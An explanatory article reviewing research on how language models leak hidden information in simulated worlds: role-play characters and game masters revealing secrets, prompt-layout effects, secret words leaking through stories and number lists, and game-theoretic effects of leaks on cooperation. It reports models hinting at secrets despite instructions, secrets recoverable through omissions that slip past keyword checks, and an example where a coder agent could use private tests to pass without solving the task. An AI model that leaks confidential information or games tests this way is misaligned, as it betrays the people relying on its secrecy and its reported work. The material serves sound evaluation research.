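The private message resembles Ben's offer to Chloe. If Ana sees Ben send Chloe a message, she should learn only that he wrote to Chloe. In Zhang's scenes, characters in Ana's position usually reported the message's contents.

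The averages hide large differences between models. Mistral-Small-24B almost never used speech its character couldn't understand, but in most replies it repeated private messages and speech its character hadn't heard. Gemma-4-12B scored 79 points on private messages and 24 on hidden actions. A model that passes a test with one kind of secret may therefore fail with another.

Many simulators record access as a list of who perceived each event, such as the one produced by *Orchestrated Reality*'s perception radius. Zhang compared a membership list with a flag on the event that directly marks whether the character perceived it. Net use was higher with the list than with the flag, by 18 points for unheard speech, 29 for unknown languages and 33 for hidden actions, but only 3 for private messages. Both versions contain the same information, but the list requires the model to check whether its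 character is on it.

Zhang also tested four of the models with the question delayed until after four neutral exchanges between the character and the companion. Net use changed by less than 5 points for three kinds of secret and rose from 43 to 58 for unknown languages. The hidden event stayed in the prompt throughout, so the result shows that a character still uses a secret after a few turns of small talk, but not that it would do so after the text was removed.

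Zhang then had the same four models choose, in character, which of two places to search, and varied which place the hidden fact pointed to. A character without access to the fact should choose the same way in both versions. Instead, the switch raised the rate of choosing the indicated place by 63 points for unheard speech, 55 for unknown languages, 49 for hidden actions and 56 for private messages. The reply gives only the chosen place, so it doesn't show why the character went there. In a log of a simulated society, the choice would look like a lucky search or a good inference.

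### Models that keep the boundary

Zhang ran the core conditions of Study 1 on six proprietary models and on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model much larger than the other 11. The companion always asked what the speakers had said, the question that draws out the most leaks. The results should therefore be compared with the 11 smaller open-weight models' averages on that question, which are 82 points for unknown languages and 87 for unheard speech.

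| Model | Unknown language (points) | Unheard speech (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 |

The slightly negative score means that Gemini 3.8 Flash's replies included the twin's fact a little more often than the scene's own, which can happen by chance when both rates are near zero. All six proprietary models used the content in about 99 percent of replies where the character was allowed to know it, so the task is clearly solvable and their good scores did not come from refusing to talk.

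Claude Sonnet 5.5 is the exception among the six models. The direct flag helped the open-weight models, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 36 points with it, higher than the 26 it scored when the scene only listed the character's languages. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered every question about the boundary correctly, but its characters still crossed it about as often as those of much smaller models.

Gemini 3.1 Pro slipped on unheard speech about 9 percent of the time. If a game master slipped at that rate each day, Ana would have about an 85 percent chance of receiving the secret at least once in the earlier 20-day example. Nobody has tested whether the rate for characters also applies to game masters, or whether slips on different days are independent.

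### The same scene in another layout

Gemma-4-31B looked inconsistent. It used unheard speech at 51 points in Study 1 and at only 4 in the first scenes of Study 2, although the boundary was the same. Qwen3.8-27B dropped from 60 to 9. To find the cause, Zhang started from Study 2's prompts and swapped in parts of Study 1's prompts, first one at a time and then all four together. The parts were the general instructions, the character sheet, the layout of the scene data and the companion's question. Some of the results for unheard speech, in points of net use, were:

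| Model | Study 2 prompt | Layout swapped | Character sheet swapped | Question swapped | Instructions swapped | All four swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 61 | 1 | 14 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9 | 19 | 68 | 9 | 10 | 78 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 31 | 87 | 70 | 100 | 26 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.5 | 8.9 | 15.1 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | not run | not run | 21.4 |

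None of the swaps gave the character new information or relaxed the boundary. Gemma-4-31B stopped complying when the scene data was rearranged, and Qwen3.8-27B stopped complying when the character description was replaced. Both effects recurred when Zhang repeated the swaps on 96 new scenes, where changing the layout alone raised Gemma-4-31B from 0 to 96 points. Across the 11 open-weight models, swapping all four parts raised the average from 64 to 97. The four proprietary models missing from the table stayed at or below 1 point.

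Someone who tested Gemma-4-31B only with Study 2's prompts would have concluded that it was safe. A Concordia designer makes comparable changes to the prompt by choosing another prefab, reordering the components or rewriting a character's biography. Zhang's evidence suggests that a model that scores well in one simulation won't necessarily score well in another with a different prompt, and for some models the two scores can differ by almost the whole scale.

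### Authors, narrators and thinking

Zhang offers an explanation based on the models' training data. Fiction often translates foreign speech for the reader and describes what a character failed to notice, so the models may be more used to continuing a scene with everything in view. If so, a model should do about as badly in role-play as when it writes the character's line as the scene's author. Study 3 tested this with the direct question. In the author role, the open-weight models scored 76 points for unknown languages and 81 for unheard speech, each 6 points below role-play. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because Zhang did not examine the models' internal workings. The proprietary models were presumably trained on a lot of fiction too, and most of them did not voice what the character couldn't perceive.

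In a third version, the models wrote as a narrator describing the scene, and net use rose to 95 and 97 points. This condition is a check on the other results, because it shows that the models could find and state the hidden content. The figures are not a game master's failure rate. A game master is also a narrator, but Zhang did not ask the narrator to write for a character who must not learn the secret. A narrator describing a scene to a reader may mention a remark that one character missed.

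Study 3 is relevant to how a game master stores events. When models were asked to describe what happened, with no recipient specified, they included the hidden fact almost every time. A game master writes an event statement in response to the same kind of request, so the statement will probably contain the hidden fact. Study 3 did not include the next step, in which the game master turns the statement into one agent's observation.

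Many models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which developers call thinking. Zhang switched it on for seven open-weight models. Net use for unknown languages did not change measurably (+0.8 points, 95 percent interval −1.5 to 3.1). For unheard speech it fell by 8.5 points, almost entirely because Qwen3.8-27B dropped from 73 to 18. That model also made better use of what its character was allowed to know. GLM-4.7-Flash got worse with unknown languages, rising from 63 to 89 points. In one case it wrote in its reasoning that two people were gossiping in a language the character doesn't understand, then gave the location of the wallet in its reply.

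Claude Sonnet 5.5 responded much better to extra reasoning. When its reasoning effort was raised from low to high, its net use for unknown languages fell from 26 points to 3, and its permitted use did not fall. This was one model in one condition, and Zhang ran the other proprietary models only at the lowest setting their makers allow. Extra reasoning may help models that are already fairly close to compliance, but two cases are not enough to tell.

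### From characters to game masters

Zhang tested short scenes that each hide one fact, not long scenes with many characters. A game master for a simulated society may hold dozens of facts, each with its own list of people who may know it. Zhang's rate could therefore be too high or too low for game masters. It could be too high because Zhang's companions often asked about the hidden event directly, while nobody asks a game master to tell Ana what Ben is hiding. It could be too low because Zhang's scenes stated the limits of the character's perception, often in a flag beside the event, while Concordia's event statements are ordinary sentences that need not record who may know them. Giving a model only what its character can perceive stopped the problem in Zhang's tests, but a game master that resolves everyone's actions needs more than one character's view.

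A direct test would need a model that holds a secret, writes to a recipient who must not have it, and also faces a matched version of the scene. Published evaluations of model-run worlds have some of these features. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) has a model simulate a phone's apps and settings for an AI agent. The simulator's instructions contain rules that the agent must discover, such as a device that refuses to connect before pairing. The paper uses Claude Opus 4.5 as the simulator because it produced the same world states in 98.6 percent of repeated runs. That figure does not measure secrecy, since a simulator that revealed the same hidden rule every time would be perfectly consistent. The design does leave less room for leaks, because each action comes with a specification of what the simulator should return.

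*CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a complete game master that runs short *Dungeons & Dragons* adventures. The designers required originality, coherence, adaptability and respect for the rules, and nine experienced players filled in a questionnaire after trying it. None of its 14 questions covers whether the game master gave away something the players should have had to find. A second model, with the state of the room in its prompt, rejects actions that don't fit the game and explains why. These explanations are one possible route for private facts to leak, and all nine players had at least one action rejected.

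*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (Bronder, 2026) came closer to checking the narration itself. In its text adventure, code decides what happens and a model, Claude Haiku 4.5, describes the result to the player. A scanner flags any narrated fact that the player could act on and that doesn't trace back to the code's output. It flagged 35 of 60 games when the narrator wrote in the style of a work log and 29 of 60 when it wrote like a heroic saga. Bronder calls these leaks, but the narrator never received the location of the goal or any of the other secrets, so it must have made the facts up. Comparing the messages the player received with only the code's output cannot show whether a fact was invented or leaked. Zhang's twin scenes can, because an invented fact should match its own scene no more often than the twin.

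The nearest independent test of one model writing to several recipients comes from software work. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a model briefs a team of AI agents. The model receives a list of roles, such as coder and reviewer, and 7 to 13 pieces of information. It first lists which pieces each role should get, then writes the briefings. An answer passes only if it gives every role all the pieces it needs and no others.

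Across 33 commercial models, the average pass rate was 17.2 percent. GPT-5.5 did best at 62 percent, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol passed 36 percent. In the listing task, models gave roles an average of 2.2 pieces of information per scenario that they shouldn't have had, and GPT-5.5 gave 0.5. Most of these extras are probably harmless, because the task counts anything a role doesn't need, even if the role could safely see it. But some would matter a great deal, as when a coder in an example from Sun and colleagues receives the private tests meant for the reviewer and can then write code that passes them without solving the problem.

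Listing the pieces of information corresponds to a game master's job of deciding who noticed an event, and writing the briefings corresponds to telling them about it. Sun and colleagues report results for the best model from each of ten companies, and eight of the ten passed less often when they wrote the briefings than when they listed the pieces. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 fell from 39 to 24 percent. This resembles Zhang's finding that models can state a boundary and still violate it in their writing. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because the program checks briefings for distinctive phrases from each piece of information and can mark a good paraphrase as an omission.

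## Hints that carry a secret without stating it

Zhang's program counts a leak only when a reply names the hidden object or place. A game master that never mentions Ben's catch could pass that test and still tell Ana a good deal about it by repeatedly describing how low his boat sits in the water. Searching her observations for "16" or "offer" would find nothing. The studies that measure such hints put a secret in a model's prompt and have it write stories, finish sentences or answer routine requests, but none tests a game master.

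### A secret word and an unrelated story

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) put a secret word in a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. They told the model not to mention, refer to or hint at the word, then asked for a short story on any subject. The 15 words included objects such as "violin", abstractions such as "patience", and plainer words such as "margin" and "Tuesday".

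The same model then read two stories with different secrets and picked the one that matched a given word. Guessing at random would be right 50 percent of the time. Holtzman and West showed each pair in both orders because several models tended to pick whichever story came first. In a harder version, the model saw one story and had up to 20 guesses at the word.

No story contained its secret word. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to keep "violin" secret, it wrote about a woman who finds "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant" and draws a bow across it. The reader named the word on its first guess. The table also includes results for a stricter instruction, which told the writer to avoid any theme or image associated with the word.

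| Writer and reader | Right story picked, "don't reveal" (%) | Right story picked, "avoid all associations" (%) | Word named within 20 guesses, "don't reveal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 26.7 | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 25.0 | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 47.5 | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 26.0 | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9 | 30.3 | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6 | 21.0 | 0 of 30 |
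| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 8.8 | 1 of 30 |

The instruction "don't reveal" made most models leak less. Without it, readers matched the stories of four of the five main models 97 to 100 percent of the time. The instruction lowered that rate by 20 to 27 percentage points for Llama 4, DeepSeek and Sonnet, and by more for GPT-5.4. It made no difference for Claude Opus 4.6. Readers matched its stories 78 percent of the time with or without the instruction.

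Leakage also depended on what the model had to write. Short jokes leaked nothing, because Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. Five-paragraph essays leaked only for Llama 4. Smaller models leaked less. Readers identified the secret at chance level from the writing of Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and 84 percent of the time from that of the 70-billion one. Telling the writer to concentrate on a second, decoy word reduced leakage most for Llama 4. Its readers' accuracy on the real secret fell to 51 percent, but they identified the decoy 71 percent of the time.

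Short observations are not necessarily safe. The jokes leaked nothing because their text stayed the same when the secret changed. Similarly, a one-line observation to Ana is safe only if the game master would have written the same line had Chloe overfished instead of Ben.

These rates probably don't apply unchanged to a game master. Holtzman and West's prompts contained little besides the secret, and they suspect that other material in a longer prompt might obscure its influence. A game master also has fewer free choices than a model writing a story about anything, because an observation has to report what happened. But it still chooses the weather, the mood and which boat to describe, and the secret could affect those choices.

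### Hiding harder

Under the stricter instruction, most models wrote stories that pointed away from the secret. To hide "patience", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at over ninety. When asked which story went with "patience", the reader usually picked the other one. A reader who reversed every answer would be right 75 percent of the time with Opus's stories and 91 percent with GPT-5.4's.

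Holtzman and West also interpret the scores below 50 percent in the "don't reveal" column as a signal that points to the wrong answer. The evidence for this is weaker, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's score is only slightly below chance and DeepSeek scored exactly 50 percent when it read GPT-5.4's stories.

With the stricter instruction, readers named the word in 2 of 210 attempts instead of 45. That may not be enough protection when a reader has only a few possibilities to choose between. If Ana already thinks that either Ben or Chloe cheated, her task is much closer to the two-option test than to finding one word in a whole dictionary.

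Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, found the same kind of avoidance with numbers. They told eight proprietary models to protect a number, then sent them harmless requests, such as asking for a list of numbers with as many digits as the secret. They trained a small model to guess the secret from each target model's answers. At best, it recovered two-digit secrets every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and complete four-digit secrets 82 percent of the time from Opus. Their explanation is that a model protecting 37 leaves 37 out of its lists. On Opus, the most emphatic secrecy instruction made the secret easier to recover, with 64 percent accuracy per digit, compared with 5 percent under a terse instruction and 10 percent by chance.

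Ana couldn't realistically carry out this attack. The guessing model had to learn from many samples of one particular model's output, and open-ended requests revealed almost nothing. This is consistent with the story experiment, because a violin suggests scenes and characters in a way that a random number doesn't. Ben's 16 boxes are probably harder to detect from theme than his greed or his bribe.

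Fairoze and colleagues also tested facts expressed in words. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 random subsets of one user's stored memories, such as a health condition, and had it do routine writing tasks. A trained classifier then predicted from the text whether a given memory had been in the prompt. It predicted yes 32 percentage points more often when the memory was there than when it wasn't. The difference was 6 points for a model that read the text looking for the memory. A researcher who asks a language model to flag leaks in Ana's observations is therefore using the weaker method.

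### Semantic leakage

Details from a prompt can show up as hints in a model's writing even when none of them is secret. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, gave GPT-4o the opening "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", and it continued with "eucalyptus leaves". They call this *semantic leakage*, meaning that the sense of a word in the prompt unduly influences the text that follows.

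To measure this leakage, they paired each of 109 prompts with a control that left the concept out, in this example "His favorite food is". They then counted how often the answer to the full prompt was closer in meaning to the concept than the answer to the control was. A model with no leakage would score 50 percent. All 13 models scored higher, between 61 and 86 percent depending on the model and on the software that judged similarity. Llama models trained to follow instructions leaked more than the versions without that training.

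In these prompts the same man likes koalas and eats the food, so the model might just be exaggerating one person's traits. A game master may have to describe Ana's morning while knowing a secret about Ben. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested prompts about two people, such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still leaked, and four leaked more than they did with one person.

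The effect extended to stereotypes. Models guessed that a person was female 14 percent of the time when the prompt described someone walking down the street, and 35 percent of the time when the person walked past a place or thing associated with women, such as a cosmetics store. Averaged over male and female associations, passing by shifted the guesses 73 percent as much as active involvement did. If game masters behave similarly, Ben's hidden plan could affect a description that has nothing to do with him, so that Ana reads, for example, that a gull has just stolen a fish from somebody's basket.

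In *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, Smilga (2025) tested whether smaller models leak less, using four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The smallest model had the lowest leakage score in three of four comparisons and the second lowest in the other. But leakage didn't rise steadily with size. The 3-billion model scored higher than the 7-billion one in three of the four comparisons, mostly because it repeated words from its prompt.

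The small models' better scores are a weak reason to use them as game masters, because these models often continued a sentence the same way whatever the prompt had mentioned. For example, a woman saw a tree in the yard whether the house was black, green, brown or orange. A game master that ignored its prompt this much would leak little, but it would also be bad at telling Ana what happened.

### Why a guessing game needs private notes

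Holtzman and West cite *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) as a theoretical foundation for their results. The paper proves that a standard chat model can't both keep a secret and stay consistent with it. Such a model produces each piece of text from the text before it, and in an ordinary chat nothing else carries over from one turn to the next.

The proof concerns a host who privately picks a secret at the start of a game and then answers questions by a fixed rule. Baldelli and colleagues define the two requirements as follows:

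- **Consistency:** there is one fixed secret, and every answer is the one the rule gives for that secret.
- **Secrecy:** until the rules of the game settle the matter, the conversation leaves at least two possible secrets open.

Suppose the host has to think of a whole number from 1 to 4. The player asks whether it is more than 2, and the host says no. The numbers 1 and 2 are still possible. Now the player asks, "Is it 1?" If the secret is 1, the host must say yes, and if it is 2, the host must say no. But the conversation so far is identical in both cases, and the model's answer depends only on the conversation. It therefore says yes with the same probability $p$ either way. The chance of a wrong answer is $1-p$ if the secret is 1 and $p$ if the secret is 2, and

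$$(1-p) + p = 1.$$

Consistency requires both chances to be zero, but one of them must be at least a half. A larger model or a different sampling method changes $p$ but not the sum. The host can avoid this by writing "My number is 1" in the conversation, but that reveals the secret.

The theorem assumes that the model has no private notes and that some question can separate the remaining candidates. Its definition of secrecy is weak, so a host who narrows a thousand words down to two has still kept the secret. Its definition of consistency is strict. A host who never picks a number, but makes up answers that always leave some number possible, would fool the player and still fail the definition.

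Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether models that claim to have thought of a number have really done so. They asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate trials whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If a model has one number in mind and answers honestly, the ten probabilities of "yes" add up to 1. Seven models always said no, giving a sum of zero. One version of GPT-4o came close to 1, with a sum of 1.085, but its sum was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3.

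Baldelli and colleagues tested private notes as a remedy. They had models host Hangman, copied the conversation after four turns, and asked each copy a different question about the secret word. Models without notes gave consistent answers in 2 to 12 percent of games. When a fixed procedure rewrote a private page of notes at every turn, the figure was 76 to 100 percent. In a second game, where the model played a patient with a hidden illness, the figure with the same procedure ranged from 18 to 96 percent.

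### A game master that has notes

Concordia's game master has its own memory, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It can store the fact that Ben landed 16 boxes, reduce the fish in the bay accordingly, and tell Ana only the total. It usually doesn't have to invent the secret, because Ben's model supplies the plan.

The problem with the notes is that they put the secret in the model's prompt. In the Hangman experiment, a typical page of notes states the secret word outright, and the program puts the whole page into the prompt for the next reply. Holtzman and West's story writers also had the secret in their prompt the whole time, so the theorem can't explain why they leaked it. The theorem describes a model with nowhere to keep a secret.

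High scores at Hangman don't show that private notes are safe from hints, because Baldelli and colleagues counted a leak only if the secret itself appeared in the conversation. A Hangman host also mostly reports letters, blanks and remaining lives, while a game master that writes prose from similar notes has many more ways to reveal a secret.

### Gaps, length, order and tone

An observation can also reveal a secret through its form. No study has measured this in a game master's output, so the claims below about the fishers are inferences, with measurements from other settings where they exist.

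A missing observation can leak a secret. Suppose Ana normally reads a line each evening about what Chloe is doing. On the evening when Ben makes his offer, the game master correctly decides that Ana cannot see the meeting and sends her nothing. If Ana would have read that Chloe was mending nets had Chloe stayed home, the silence depends on the secret and leaks it. If Ana also gets nothing on ordinary evenings when Chloe is out of sight, she learns nothing from the silence.

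Holtzman and West found a real example of this. Under the instruction to avoid all associations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, even for secrets as unrelated as "violin" and "copper". When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. Someone who had read all 15 stories could therefore narrow the search for the "lighthouse" story to the four or five without a lighthouse. This is only one case, but it shows that a clue can appear only when a reader compares several texts. Ana could make such comparisons because she keeps her observations in memory.

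*Time Will Tell* (2024) shows that the length of a model's output can reveal whether the model classified a text as positive or negative, even to someone who cannot read the output. Fairoze and colleagues also list length and formatting among the features that can carry a secret. The game master might write Ana one sentence on a quiet evening and three on the evening of the offer, because its prompt contains more events. The extra length would probably be the same whether Ben bribed Chloe or Chloe bribed Ben. Ana could therefore infer that something is going on before the harbour office posts the total, but not who is behind it.

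**The timing of a turn.** *Timeability of Extensive-Form Games* (2015), a game theory paper, describes how a player who can see the clock may learn from the timing of her turn what the rules meant to hide, such as whether another player has already moved. One remedy is to give each player a fixed time slot, regardless of who moves first in the game. The paper includes a proof that every game can be timed this way at least approximately, although some would take impractically long to play. In Concordia's sequential engine, the game master may generate the order of turns. If it gives Ben and Chloe an extra exchange to settle their deal, Ana's turn comes late, and she could notice the delay if she receives the time with each observation.

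A game master can leak a secret through a single adverb. Suppose Ben's model writes only that he greets Ana, and the game master tells her that he greets her nervously. Suppose also that the game master adds this word on 60 percent of days when Ben has overfished and on 20 percent of days when Chloe has. If Ana had no idea which of the two had cheated, the word should raise her suspicion of Ben from 50 to 75 percent. If the same person cheats again the next day and the word appears again independently, she should be 90 percent sure it was Ben, even though neither observation mentions fish.

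## What leaked intentions and offers do to agreement and coordination

An agent that receives a leak may simply accept a reasonable price or join a partner in a risky venture that pays off for both, so a researcher who counts deals and joint ventures will record the leak's effect as cooperation. The evidence comes from game theory, which gives exact answers for simple cases with perfectly rational players, and from a few experiments comparing agents that keep their secrets with a single model that writes every side of a conversation.

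### Selling an engine

Suppose Chloe has a spare outboard engine. Ana would pay up to $v$ thousand dollars for it, and Chloe would not sell it for less than $c$ thousand. Each knows only her own figure and thinks the other's is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. When $v$ is greater than $c$, which happens half the time, a sale at a price between the two figures helps both.

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analyzed a rule for this kind of sale. The buyer and seller each write down a price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. Otherwise the seller keeps the engine.

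Neither of them should write her true figure. Suppose Ana always bids $\tfrac23 v+\tfrac1{12}$, so that her bids spread evenly between $\tfrac1{12}$ and $\tfrac34$. If Chloe raises her asking price $s$ by a tiny amount, the final price rises by half that amount in every sale that still happens, and the chance of such a sale is proportional to $\tfrac34-s$. She also loses the sales in which Ana's bid was only just high enough, each of which earned her $s-c$. The two effects balance when

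$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac34-s\right)=s-c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\tfrac23c+\tfrac14.$$

The same calculation from Ana's side shows that her bid is the best reply to this asking price. The two strategies therefore form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player gains by changing her own strategy alone. A sale happens when

$$\tfrac23v+\tfrac1{12}\;\ge\;\tfrac23c+\tfrac14,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad v-c\;\ge\;\tfrac14.$$

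The chance of this is $\tfrac12\left(\tfrac34\right)^2=\tfrac9{32}$, or about 28 percent. Suppose the game master leaks both figures. Ana and Chloe can then see that a deal is possible whenever $v$ is greater than $c$, and if they settle on the midpoint, they trade in 50 percent of encounters, even though their preferences haven't changed.

People in laboratory experiments do hold back in roughly this way. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) reports two experiments of 50 rounds each, in which buyers' and sellers' prices agreed well with the Chatterjee-Samuelson equilibrium.

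### Why a better rule would not help

Other bargaining rules would also lose some deals under the same conditions. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can produce every worthwhile sale if the two private figures come from overlapping ranges, both players can refuse to take part, and nobody outside adds money. This holds for any number of offers, messages or mediators.

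If a procedure completed every worthwhile sale of the engine, a buyer with value $v$ would get it with probability $v$. To stop her from pretending to value it less, the procedure would have to leave her an expected gain of at least $v^2/2$, which averages $\tfrac16$ over all buyers. Sellers would need another $\tfrac16$ on average for the same reason. But the sales would create an average gain of only $\tfrac16$ in total, so an outsider would have to contribute the missing $\tfrac16$.

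Myerson and Satterthwaite also show that no procedure can achieve a larger total gain here than the split-the-difference equilibrium. Their condition limits the number of sales as well, because the buyer's figure must exceed the seller's by at least $\tfrac12$ on average across completed sales. The most sales are possible if pairs are added in order, starting with the largest difference, until the average falls to $\tfrac12$. The last pairs added differ by $\tfrac14$, which is the same cutoff as before. Rational players with private figures therefore cannot trade in more than $\tfrac9{32}$ of encounters, however they bargain.

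A leak is only one possible explanation for a 45 percent deal rate in a simulated market with these preferences. A model trained to be helpful and honest might well naively write down its true figures, and agents that did so would complete all 50 percent without learning anything about each other.

The deal rate also exaggerates the benefit of the leak. Deals rise by 78 percent, from 28 to 50 in every 100 encounters, but the total gain rises by only 19 percent, from $\tfrac9{64}$ to $\tfrac16$. Private information prevents the sales in which the buyer values the item only slightly more than the seller does, so those sales add little gain.

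### When only one offer leaks

A game master is more likely to leak one fact than to reveal everything evenly. Suppose it tells Ana the price Chloe has written down, and Chloe, unaware of this, asks the same price she would have asked without the leak. If Chloe's own figure is above $\tfrac34$, assume she asks for that figure, since no equilibrium bid is that high. Ana now bids exactly Chloe's price whenever the engine is worth more to her than that.

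When Ana can read Chloe's sealed offer, the deal rate rises from $\tfrac9{32}$ (28 percent) to $\tfrac{13}{32}$ (41 percent). Ana's average gain goes up by 48 percent and Chloe's goes down by 22 percent. Chloe sells more often, but she no longer benefits when Ana's bid would have been well above her price. An analyst who looked only at the number of deals would think the two agents were getting along better.

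### Acting on a partner's intention

Leaks remove a reason to hold back in bargaining, while in coordination games they affect how much players trust each other. The standard example of a coordination game that depends on trust is the *stag hunt*, in which two players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If both hunt the stag, each gets 4 points, but a player who hunts it alone gets 0. A hare is worth 3 points whatever the other player does. In the harbour, the stag could be a net that takes two boats to haul, and the hare a day of fishing with a handline.

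If Ana believes that Ben will bring his boat with probability $q$, the net is worth $4q$ points to her on average. The handline is worth 3, so she should choose the net only if she is more than 75 percent sure that he will bring the boat. If she starts at 60 percent, the net is worth 2.4 points, and she takes the handline.

Ben has already decided, and the game master hints at his decision in Ana's morning observation, for instance by mentioning that he is clearing his deck for the big net. Suppose such hints point the right way 90 percent of the time, whatever he has decided. By Bayes' rule, a hint that he is coming raises Ana's belief to

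$$\frac{0.6\times0.9}{0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.1}=\frac{0.54}{0.58}\approx 93\%.$$

The net is now worth about 3.7 points, so Ana brings her boat. If her original 60 percent estimate was accurate, the leak raises the share of encounters in which the two haul the net together from zero to 54 percent. Both are better off on average. A researcher reading the log will see Ana take a risk on a partner who had promised nothing, which might fit their definition of trust.

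The hint can be much less reliable than this. A source that is right two times out of three is enough to raise Ana's estimate that Ben is coming from 60 to 75 percent. If the game master uses an adverb on 60 percent of days when Ben is coming and 20 percent of days when he isn't, seeing that adverb would raise her estimate from 60 to 82 percent.

This calculation assumes that the agent acts on its beliefs. If the model behind Ana doesn't do this, a leak might change what she would say about Ben without changing her choice.

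The effect also depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so learning that Ben intends to cooperate gives Ana no selfish reason to cooperate too. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect when they play such dilemmas only once, with or without extra reasoning. A binding contract with payments between players, or a mediator to whom they could delegate the decision, restored cooperation most effectively. High cooperation rates in a one-shot dilemma are thus unusual for recent models, but a leaked intention is a less obvious explanation for them than in a stag hunt. Repeated dilemmas are different because a leak can affect who gets punished.

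### One writer, separate agents and mind readers

Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, tested what happens to language-model agents when the secrets between them disappear. They used Sotopia, an environment with 90 social scenarios and 40 characters. Each character has a private goal, such as buying a chair for $80, and a profile that includes secrets. Zhou and colleagues produced conversations in three ways:

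- **One writer:** a single model sees both characters' goals and secrets and writes the whole conversation at once, as a script.
- **Separate agents:** each character has its own model calls, which contain only that character's information.
- **Mind readers:** the characters are still separate agents, but each one's prompt also includes the other's goal and secrets.

Although none of these is a game master, the mind readers are the closest equivalent to agents whose game master leaks everything, and the single writer resembles a game master that also decides what everyone says.

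Zhou and colleagues ran 450 simulations for each model in each setting. GPT-4 then scored from 0 to 10 how well the characters had achieved their goals.

| Model | Separate agents | Mind readers | One writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.95 | 7.45 | 8.44 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7.49 | 8.30 | 8.40 |

Letting agents see each other's private information raised the scores of both models. This accounts for nearly nine tenths of the gap between separate agents and one model writing both sides for Mixtral, but only about a third for GPT-3.5. The rest of the gap comes from having one model write both sides.

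The results also differed by scenario. In the cooperative task, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common. The mind readers did about as well as the single writer, and both did significantly better than the separate agents. In one example, Donovan and Benjamin each know five people, and only Jacob is on both lists. In the script, Donovan asks about Jacob almost immediately, though a blind first guess would be right only one time in five. When Donovan was a separate agent, he asked about Chris and then Demetrius. On average, the shared friend's name first came up 13% of the way through the scripts and 39% of the way through the conversations between separate agents.

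Sotopia's score for keeping secrets barely reflected this. On a scale that goes down to −10, GPT-3.5 scored −0.05 with separate agents and −0.13 with the single writer. The name of a mutual friend probably didn't count as one of the characters' secrets.

In the competitive task, the characters haggle over second-hand goods. The single writer had them agree on a sale in 94 percent of conversations, compared with 30 percent for separate agents, who tended to walk away when a deal looked unlikely. (The 30 percent is close to the 28 percent in the engine example only by coincidence, because these characters had target prices rather than limits drawn evenly from a range.) The mind readers knew the other side's goal but still scored significantly lower than the single writer, probably because two agents who can see that a deal is possible still have to agree on a price.

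### Learning the style without the secrets

Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 further on 1,252 scripts by the single writer and had the trained model play separate agents that could not see each other's information. These agents agreed on a sale in 93 percent of the haggling conversations but barely improved at the friend-finding task. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model had picked up an agreeable manner from the scripts, but could not name the right friend, as the scripts do, without knowing who it was. However, an appendix table lists the trained model's scores as 9.78 for friend-finding and 2.73 for haggling, which conflicts with this account. The size of the two effects is uncertain, though the sale rates fit the explanation.

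The deal rate alone is poor evidence of a leak, because agents with no forbidden information reached the same 93 percent as an author who knew everything. Donovan's early mention of Jacob is much better evidence, because an agreeable manner doesn't explain why Donovan would name Jacob first.

Human judges don't necessarily notice the problem either. They rated the single writer's scripts as more natural than the separate agents' conversations, which were longer and more repetitive. After training, the separate agents used about 15 words per turn, and the judges no longer showed a significant preference.

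Researchers may not know which of these settings a published simulation used. The paper on *Generative Agents*, the simulated town that Park and colleagues published in 2023, didn't specify the setting, so Zhou and colleagues had to read the code. They found that an early version generated conversations in roughly the same way as their own single writer.

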